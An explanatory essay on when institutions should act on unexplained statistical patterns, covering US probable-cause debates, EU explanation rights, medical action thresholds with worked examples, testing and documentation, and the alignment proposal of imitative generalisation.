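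### Searching a house

American police generally need "probable cause", meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime, to search a house. Suppose a program flags houses based on electricity use, deliveries and shopping, and police find drugs in 80% of the houses it flags. Nobody can explain what makes these houses stand out.

Kiel Brennan-Marquez argues in *Plausible Cause* (2017) that such a prediction isn't enough, however accurate it is. Police must be able to explain why the facts suggest wrongdoing, and a judge must be able to examine the explanation. In the past this requirement also helped keep searches accurate, because an officer with a sensible explanation was more likely to be right. A machine can now be accurate without an explanation. Brennan-Marquez thinks explanations are still needed, because judges use them to protect other values as well as to prevent mistakes.

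For example, a judge who learned that the program relied on visits to a mosque could refuse a warrant even if the program was usually right. But the judge would only need to know that the program used this factor, not why it predicted drugs. This part of the argument is therefore stronger against inscrutable programs than against simple rules that nobody can explain.

Selbst replied the same year in the essay *A Mild Defense of Our New Machine Overlords*. In a later article, he and Barocas make an argument that also applies here. Intuition can pick out obviously good and bad reasons, but it can't judge "true patterns that exceed human imagination". They propose that developers document how they built a model, including what they tried and rejected, so that others can judge whether the developers took proper care. A judge could learn from these records which houses the developers had tested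 the program on and whether police had already suspected their owners. Careful work still wouldn't settle whether it is acceptable to search the homes of 20 innocent households in every 100.

Courts already accept evidence from one source whose workings nobody can follow, the brain of a drug-sniffing dog. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a trained dog's alert can provide probable cause if the dog's training and testing show that it is reliable. The dog is inscrutable, in Selbst and Barocas's terms, but its evidence isn't nonintuitive, because people know why the smell of drugs is a sign of drugs. The case therefore supports relying on testing, but it doesn't show that courts would accept an unexplained correlation, such as one between drugs and deliveries of cat food.

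### Explanations in the European Union

European law gives people broader rights to an explanation. In one case, a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer's credit as too poor. The customer asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached this result. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people subject to such automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

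In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the firm had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. A complicated formula would not be enough, because the explanation has to be clear and concise. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. A firm that considers the information a trade secret has to give it to the authority or court handling the case, which then decides how much the customer may see.

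The ruling requires a firm to explain what it did with an applicant's data, which the firm can do without knowing why a correlation holds. For example, it could comply by telling an applicant that she would have passed if she had moved house once in the past five years instead of four times. She would then know that moving often counted against her, which an American applicant wouldn't learn from a notice that listed only "length of residence". But she still wouldn't know why people who move often are less likely to repay.

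The same is true of Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. It gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision about them and of the decision's main elements. It applies to certain high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not car insurance. It can also apply when a person made the final decision using the system's output, a situation that the GDPR's rules on fully automated decisions often don't cover.

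In Article 86, "main elements" most naturally means the factors that counted and how much. A court could read "meaningful" more strictly and require a reason for using each factor, but the article doesn't mention causes or mechanisms. Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules that define high-risk systems, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring. Article 86 depends on those definitions, so such a delay could limit its practical effect until then.

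The closest thing to a nexus test in EU law is in the 2023 consumer credit directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026. Lenders must assess borrowers using relevant and accurate information about their income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, and may not take it from social networks. An applicant's web browser is hard to describe as a financial circumstance, even if it predicts repayment well. But a lender might still be able to use an equally baffling pattern in the applicant's bank transactions, because the directive restricts the kind of information used and doesn't require an explanation of why it predicts repayment.

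## How should one decide whether to act?

The law seldom makes a hospital, lender or employer explain a predictor before using it, so they have to decide for themselves which unexplained patterns to act on. A good decision depends on how likely the pattern is to be real, how much acting on it would help, and how much harm a mistake would do, as well as on whether experts can explain it. Some people would set a default rule in advance for everything that experts can't explain, but that rule would leave out the other three factors.

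### Keep it or drop it?

Selbst and Barocas describe two default rules for handling a strange pattern. Caruana would keep the pattern unless it is plainly wrong, while some legal scholars would drop it unless it plainly makes sense. American bank regulators leaned toward the second rule in 2011, when they advised banks to have experts confirm that a model's results made sense.

Suppose a model has 100 patterns that experts find strange, and 20 of them are real. A hospital would act on 80 false patterns if it kept them all and lose the 20 real ones if it dropped them all.

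Each rule makes some sense in the field it comes from. Hospitals have a reason to keep strange patterns, because patients may die if a real sign of danger is ignored. The legal scholars were writing about hiring models that reject more people from one group than from another, where acting on a false pattern does more harm. But the stakes also vary within a single hospital. Using skin cancer to decide who gets an extra visit from a nurse is much less risky than using it to decide who goes home, and a default rule treats the two alike.

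### The action threshold

Let q be the probability that the pattern is real, estimated from the number of patterns tried and the tests this one has passed. Let B be the average benefit of acting if the pattern is real, and C the average cost of acting if it isn't. Acting then gains, on average,

q × B − (1 − q) × C.

This is more than zero, and so better than doing nothing, whenever q is greater than C / (B + C).

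Suppose q is 0.2 and B is 10, measured in something like days of healthy life per patient. If C is 2, acting gains 2 − 1.6 = 0.4 on average, and it is worthwhile if q is above 17 percent. If C is 20, the average gain is 2 − 16 = −14, and q would have to be above 67 percent for acting to be worthwhile. So with the same evidence, a hospital should act on the pattern if a mistake would do 2 units of harm, but not if it would do 20.

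Doctors have used this rule since 1975, when Pauker and Kassirer published it as a way to decide whether to treat a patient who might have a disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the formula as 1 / (1 + B/H), where H is the harm of treating somebody who doesn't have the disease. This is the same threshold with H in place of C. *Rational decision making in medicine* describes the threshold as a link between evidence, which comes in degrees, and a yes-or-no decision.

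The threshold can be very low or very high. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* points out that doctors may treat malaria even when it isn't very likely, because it can kill quickly. They want to be almost certain that a suspicious spot on the lung is cancer before giving chemotherapy.

Djulbegovic and colleagues also give a version for treatments that prevent a future event, such as another blood clot. A doctor should treat if the patient's risk without treatment is higher than the harm of the treatment divided by the share of events it prevents. This version shows when an unexplained predictor matters. Suppose a drug prevents a fifth of pneumonia deaths but itself kills 2.5 percent of the patients who take it. The doctor should give it to patients whose risk of death is above 2.5 / 0.2 = 12.5 percent. Patients with skin cancer have a 15 percent risk if the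 pattern is real and 10 percent if it isn't. With q at 0.2, their average risk is 11 percent, so the doctor should give them the drug only if q rises above 0.5.

If the drug killed only 1 percent of patients, the threshold would be 5 percent, and every patient in the example should get the drug whether or not they had skin cancer. If it killed 4 percent, the threshold would be 20 percent and none of them should. The skin cancer pattern makes a difference only if the threshold is between 10 and 15 percent, so a hospital should check whether its threshold is in that range before it pays to find out whether the pattern is real.

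The threshold also depends on what patients care about, so Djulbegovic and colleagues weight the harm. Suppose the drug causes serious bleeding in 2.5 percent of patients instead of killing them, and a patient considers the bleeding 40 percent as bad as death. The threshold for that patient is 0.4 × 2.5 / 0.2 = 5 percent.

These numbers are hard to estimate. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports that researchers have no agreed way to determine the threshold. Many guidelines on blood clots classify a 30 percent risk of another clot within five years as high and a 3 percent risk as low, but Djulbegovic and colleagues found it unclear how anyone had calculated those figures. A rough estimate is still useful when q is far from the threshold. When q is close to it, acting and not acting are worth about the same, and it is usually better to learn more.

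Acting on an unexplained predictor may do nothing even if the pattern is real, so B in the formula has to be an average that includes that possibility. The formula also adds up benefits and losses regardless of who they affect, so it can't settle disputes about fairness, such as the one over credit scores in car insurance.

### What a test is worth

A perfect test would let the hospital act only when the pattern is real, for an average gain of 0.2 × 10 = 2 whatever C is. If C is 2, the hospital could already gain 0.4 on average by acting at once, so the test is worth up to 1.6. If C is 20, the hospital would do nothing without the test and gain nothing, so the test is worth up to 2.

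Tests can give wrong results. Suppose the hospital tries the pattern on records from another hospital with different equipment and routines, where a real pattern passes 80 percent of the time and a false one 10 percent. If the hospital acts only after a pass, its expected gain is 0.2 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.8 × 0.1 × C. When C is 2, the gain is 1.44, which is 1.04 more than it would get by acting at once.

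If C is 20, it is exactly zero. A pass raises q from 20 to 67 percent, which only just reaches the threshold, so the hospital would have no more reason to act than not to. According to the meningitis paper, a test is useful only if its result is likely to change what doctors do, so this one isn't useful. Passes at two such hospitals would be enough to justify acting, and acting only after both would gain 1.12, as long as the two hospitals don't share the habit that produced the pattern.

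*The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains the two thresholds that Pauker and Kassirer worked out for imperfect tests. If the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, the doctor should do nothing, because even a positive result wouldn't justify treatment. If it is above the upper threshold, the doctor should treat at once, because even a negative result wouldn't justify holding back. Here are the two thresholds for the test at the other hospital, with B at 10 and assuming the test is free and takes no time.

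| Cost of a mistake (C) | Do nothing if q is below | Test first if q is between | Act at once if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4% | 2.4% and 47% | 47% |
| 20 | 20% | 20% and 90% | 90% |

In both rows, testing makes sense over a wide range of q, including most of the values an unexplained pattern is likely to have. An expensive or slow test would narrow that range.

### What changes the answer

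Being able to stop can make an action worth taking when it otherwise wouldn't be. Suppose the loss of 20 builds up evenly over ten months. A hospital that noticed the mistake after one month and stopped would lose only 2, so acting would be worth 0.4 instead of −14. This works for a monitoring programme, which a hospital can cancel, but not for surgery or for sending home a patient who then dies.

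The hospital also has to notice the mistake. Mistaken refusals are hard to notice in lending, as with bail, because a lender never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid. The lender could test its rule by approving a few of them at random and tracking whether they repay, though it would lose money on some of those loans.

The number of people affected doesn't change the threshold, since it multiplies B and C equally, but it changes how much testing is worthwhile. A perfect test worth 1.6 per patient is worth 16 to a clinic with ten such patients and 16,000 to a health service with 10,000, though the test may cost about the same for both. A false pattern in a widely used model is also wrong about everyone at once, whereas some mistakes cancel out when thousands of doctors each make their own misjudgements.

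It also matters whether a person makes the final decision. Selbst and Barocas imagine one lender that automatically rejects anyone with more than a 50 percent predicted chance of default, and a credit union whose loan officers review everyone between 40 and 60 percent. Review makes sense in that range, where a small error in the model could reverse the decision. But as the bail study suggests, it is likely to help only if the loan officer knows something relevant that the model doesn't. Review does also slow decisions down, so fewer people are harmed before somebody notices a mistake.

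When staff can act on only a few cases, they have to decide which ones to choose. Amarasinghe and colleagues mention an inspection team that could check about 300 rental buildings a month and a mental health programme that could take on 200 people at a time. The inspectors will check 300 buildings whatever the model recommends. If they follow a false pattern, they miss only the hazards they would have found in other buildings, so they can reasonably try a strange predictor that the credit union should avoid.

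The stakes can change if a prediction is put to a new use, even when the model stays the same. Chicago had a list of the 400 people whom a model rated most likely to be involved in violent crime. According to Selbst and Barocas, the city sought funding for the list by promising these people more social services, but then used it only to target them for surveillance. For someone wrongly on the list, an unneeded offer of help does little harm, but police attention may do a lot. An organisation should therefore approve a predictor for a particular action, and decide again if somebody wants to use it for another.

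### Smaller steps

A hospital or lender can often use a predictor in a limited way, such as letting it decide only who gets more tests. Ziad Obermeyer proposes this for his team's heart model. He told Scientific American that he wouldn't suggest getting a defibrillator just because the model rates someone's ECG as high-risk. But he said doctors don't "have to believe the AI at all" to use it to choose whom to test further, for example with the traditional risk markers.

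This is true only if the further test can answer the question. A doctor who orders an ultrasound and gets an abnormal result has a familiar reason to act. If the result is normal, as it was for some of the people the model flagged, the doctor still has to decide whether to believe the model. The heart-monitoring patches planned for the project's next phase might be more informative, because they could detect a dangerous rhythm directly.

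A randomised pilot costs more, but it tests the action as well as the pattern. It can be worthwhile even when acting on everybody would be a mistake. Suppose 10,000 patients have the feature, and q, B and C are 0.2, 10 and 20. A hospital acts on a random 500 of them and compares them with another 500. Acting on the first 500 loses an average of 14 each, or 7,000 in total. If the pilot settles whether the pattern is real, the hospital can act on the other 9,000 only when it is real, which gains an average of 2 each, or 18,000. The overall gain is therefore 11,000. But the 500 patients would face an expected loss for the benefit of the others, so the hospital shouldn't enrol them without telling them that. It would do better to look for a gentler version of the action to try first.

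Limited use with monitoring is a weaker check, because it has no comparison group, but it is easier to arrange. A lender could start by using a new predictor only for small loans, and decide in advance what rate of missed payments would make it stop. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, suggests that AI developers do something similar to prevent misuse. They would release a weaker version of a system, see how people misuse it and whether the safeguards work, and release the full version only after fixing the problems. Starting small is useful only if the problems show up at that scale, and they may not, since borrowers who repay 200 dollars may not repay 20,000.

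### Showing the work

Selbst and Barocas recommend that developers keep records of how and why they built a model. Even if nobody knows why a feature predicts the outcome, the developers can say why they chose to use it. The records should cover what the developers were trying to achieve, what limits they worked under, which alternatives they rejected, and how the organisation uses the model's output.

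Selbst and Barocas imagine a lender whose model uses social media data and turns down more Black applicants. Some of the applicants sue, and their lawyer asks the lead engineer what social media has to do with repaying a loan. She can answer only that there is a connection in the data. If the law accepted only intuitive connections, the lender would lose at that point. With proper records, she might be able to show that her team had tried the model without the social media data and found that it turned down even more Black applicants, or that more familiar features predicted just as well but were extremely expensive to collect. Selbst and Barocas don't think either reason automatically justifies the model, especially the one about cost, but they think a court should be able to consider both.

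The first of these reasons is a strong objection to dropping strange patterns by default. If a strange feature narrows the gap between groups, a rule that drops it to protect applicants from discrimination would make them worse off.

The records also help outsiders estimate q, because they can show failed tests. A company has a motive to leave failed tests out, so the records are more convincing if the developers write down their plans before testing, as the heart researchers did before they opened their lockbox.

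Developers could publish such records or keep them private until a court or regulator asks for them. Selbst has proposed public statements modelled on the environmental impact statements that American law introduced in 1970. Developers would describe the options they considered, including doing nothing, and the public could comment on a draft. The European Union's data protection law already requires companies to assess high-risk uses of personal data in advance, but they can keep these assessments private.

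*Explaining decisions made with AI* (Leslie and Briggs, 2021) summarises guidance that the Alan Turing Institute wrote with Britain's data protection regulator. The guidance distinguishes process-based explanations, which show that an organisation designed and used a system responsibly, from outcome-based ones, which give the reasoning behind a particular decision in plain language. An employer that prefers applicants who installed their own browser could explain its process well, but it could tell a rejected applicant only that they had used Safari, not why that mattered. The guidance calls for both kinds of explanation, so documenting the process well would meet only part of it.

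Selbst and Barocas accept that some models will remain baffling even with full records. Careful developers can still be wrong, and a lender that has documented every step may still be relying on a correlation that is an artefact.

### Imitative generalisation

In all these methods, people deal with one strange pattern at a time. In 2020, Paul Christiano suggested instead building people's sense of what is plausible into the search for patterns. Beth Barnes explained a simplified version in 2021 under the name imitative generalisation. The proposal comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and is meant for cases where a machine has learned from far more data than anyone could read.

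Barnes's example is a set of photographs of dogs in which every husky happens to be standing on snow. One hypothesis is that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. Another is that a picture shows a husky if its bottom half is mostly white. Both fit the photographs perfectly, and an ordinary network may well learn the one about white pixels, which fails as soon as a husky stands on grass. People would find that hypothesis ridiculous even if they had never seen a husky. The method uses this judgement in four steps:

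1. People rate how plausible various hypotheses are, and a model learns to imitate their ratings.
2. People judge how likely the known answer to a past case would be if a given hypothesis were true, and a model learns to imitate these judgements too.
3. A computer searches for the hypothesis with the best combination of plausibility and fit.
4. People use that hypothesis to judge a random sample of new cases, and another model learns from them how to judge the rest.

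*notes on learning the prior*, a detailed discussion of the proposal from 2022, writes the goal of the search as finding the hypothesis z that maximises

log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z).

P(z) is how plausible people find the hypothesis z. The sum measures how well the hypothesis predicts the answers in all past cases, where xᵢ is what was known about a case and yᵢ is its answer. A less plausible hypothesis can score higher than a more plausible one only if it predicts those answers better.

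So the method requires more evidence for strange patterns, and if there isn't enough, it rejects them even when they are true. Suppose people give a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the hypothesis that skin cancer raises the risk of death from pneumonia from 10 to 15 percent, and 999 in 1,000 to the hypothesis that it makes no difference. The strange hypothesis starts with a handicap of ln 999, or about 6.9. If it is true and 15 percent of the patients with skin cancer die, the scores are as follows.

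| Patients with skin cancer | Deaths | Advantage in fit | Winning hypothesis | Probability that the pattern is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 30 | 2.4 | No difference | 1% |
| 500 | 75 | 6.1 | No difference | 31% |
| 600 | 90 | 7.3 | Higher risk | 61% |
| 1,000 | 150 | 12.2 | Higher risk | 99.5% |

With 500 patients, the method would select the false hypothesis. If people had considered the true hypothesis a thousand times less plausible than they did, the method would have needed more than 1,100 patients to select it.

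The table also shows that the most probable hypothesis isn't always the one to act on. With 500 patients, the pattern isn't the most probable hypothesis, but its probability of 31 percent is well above the 17 percent needed to act when the loss from a mistake is 2. With 600 patients, it is the most probable, but its 61 percent is still below the 67 percent needed when the loss is 20. Someone deciding whether to act therefore needs the probabilities, not just the most probable hypothesis. *notes on learning the prior* mentions that Christiano wanted the result to express uncertainty, but its author finds it hard to see how the method as described could produce more than a single best hypothesis.

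Unlike a default rule, plausibility ratings can help identify the more believable of two hypotheses that fit the records equally well. For example, the hypothesis that a cancer clinic simply kept better track of deaths may fit the records as well as the medical one, and people would probably find it more plausible. The method would then choose it, but only if someone or something had suggested it first.

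The biggest difficulty is that a hypothesis capturing everything a large network knows might be as long as a library. *notes on learning the prior* describes work by Geoffrey Irving, Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger on how people could rate the plausibility of such a hypothesis when they can read only a little of it at a time. Rating each statement separately doesn't work, because the chance that all of them are true depends on how they are related. If a hypothesis has 1,000 unrelated statements, each 99 percent likely to be true, that chance is about 1 in 23,000.

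Checking a few statements at a time doesn't solve this either. Suppose somebody draws a number from 1 to 4 at random, and take the statements "it is 1 or 2", "it is 1 or 3" and "it is 2 or 3". Each pair is true together a quarter of the time, but all three never are. If the third statement is "it is 1" instead, each pair is still true together a quarter of the time, and so are all three. Someone who knew only how often each pair is true together couldn't tell the two cases apart.

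Irving suspects that the hypothesis would be something like the network's own settings, which nobody can read. In that case, people would first have to work out what the network had learned, much as the heart researchers did when they morphed heartbeats. *Notes on learning the prior* asks whether it is time to give up on the proposal and study networks directly, but leaves the question open.

Learning what people find plausible looks more practical for short hypotheses. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) describes a system that considers hypotheses written in ordinary language. Its developers adjusted how plausible the system finds them until its conclusions matched people's, without having to ask anyone to explain their reasoning. But because the aim was to make the system reason like people, it would presumably learn their blind spots too.

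In 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* still listed imitative generalisation among several approaches with unsolved core problems. Google DeepMind planned to concentrate on debate, in which AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges. Debate relies on arguments, but the paper acknowledges that an AI may have reasons it can't put into words, including correlations in a large dataset. It calls for oversight methods that take such reasons into account anyway. Irving, commenting on *notes on learning the prior*, considers the more cautious option of letting a system act only on knowledge that people can interpret. A hospital that did this would be safe from artefacts that nobody can recognise, but it would have to ignore the skin cancer pattern even after 1,000 patients.
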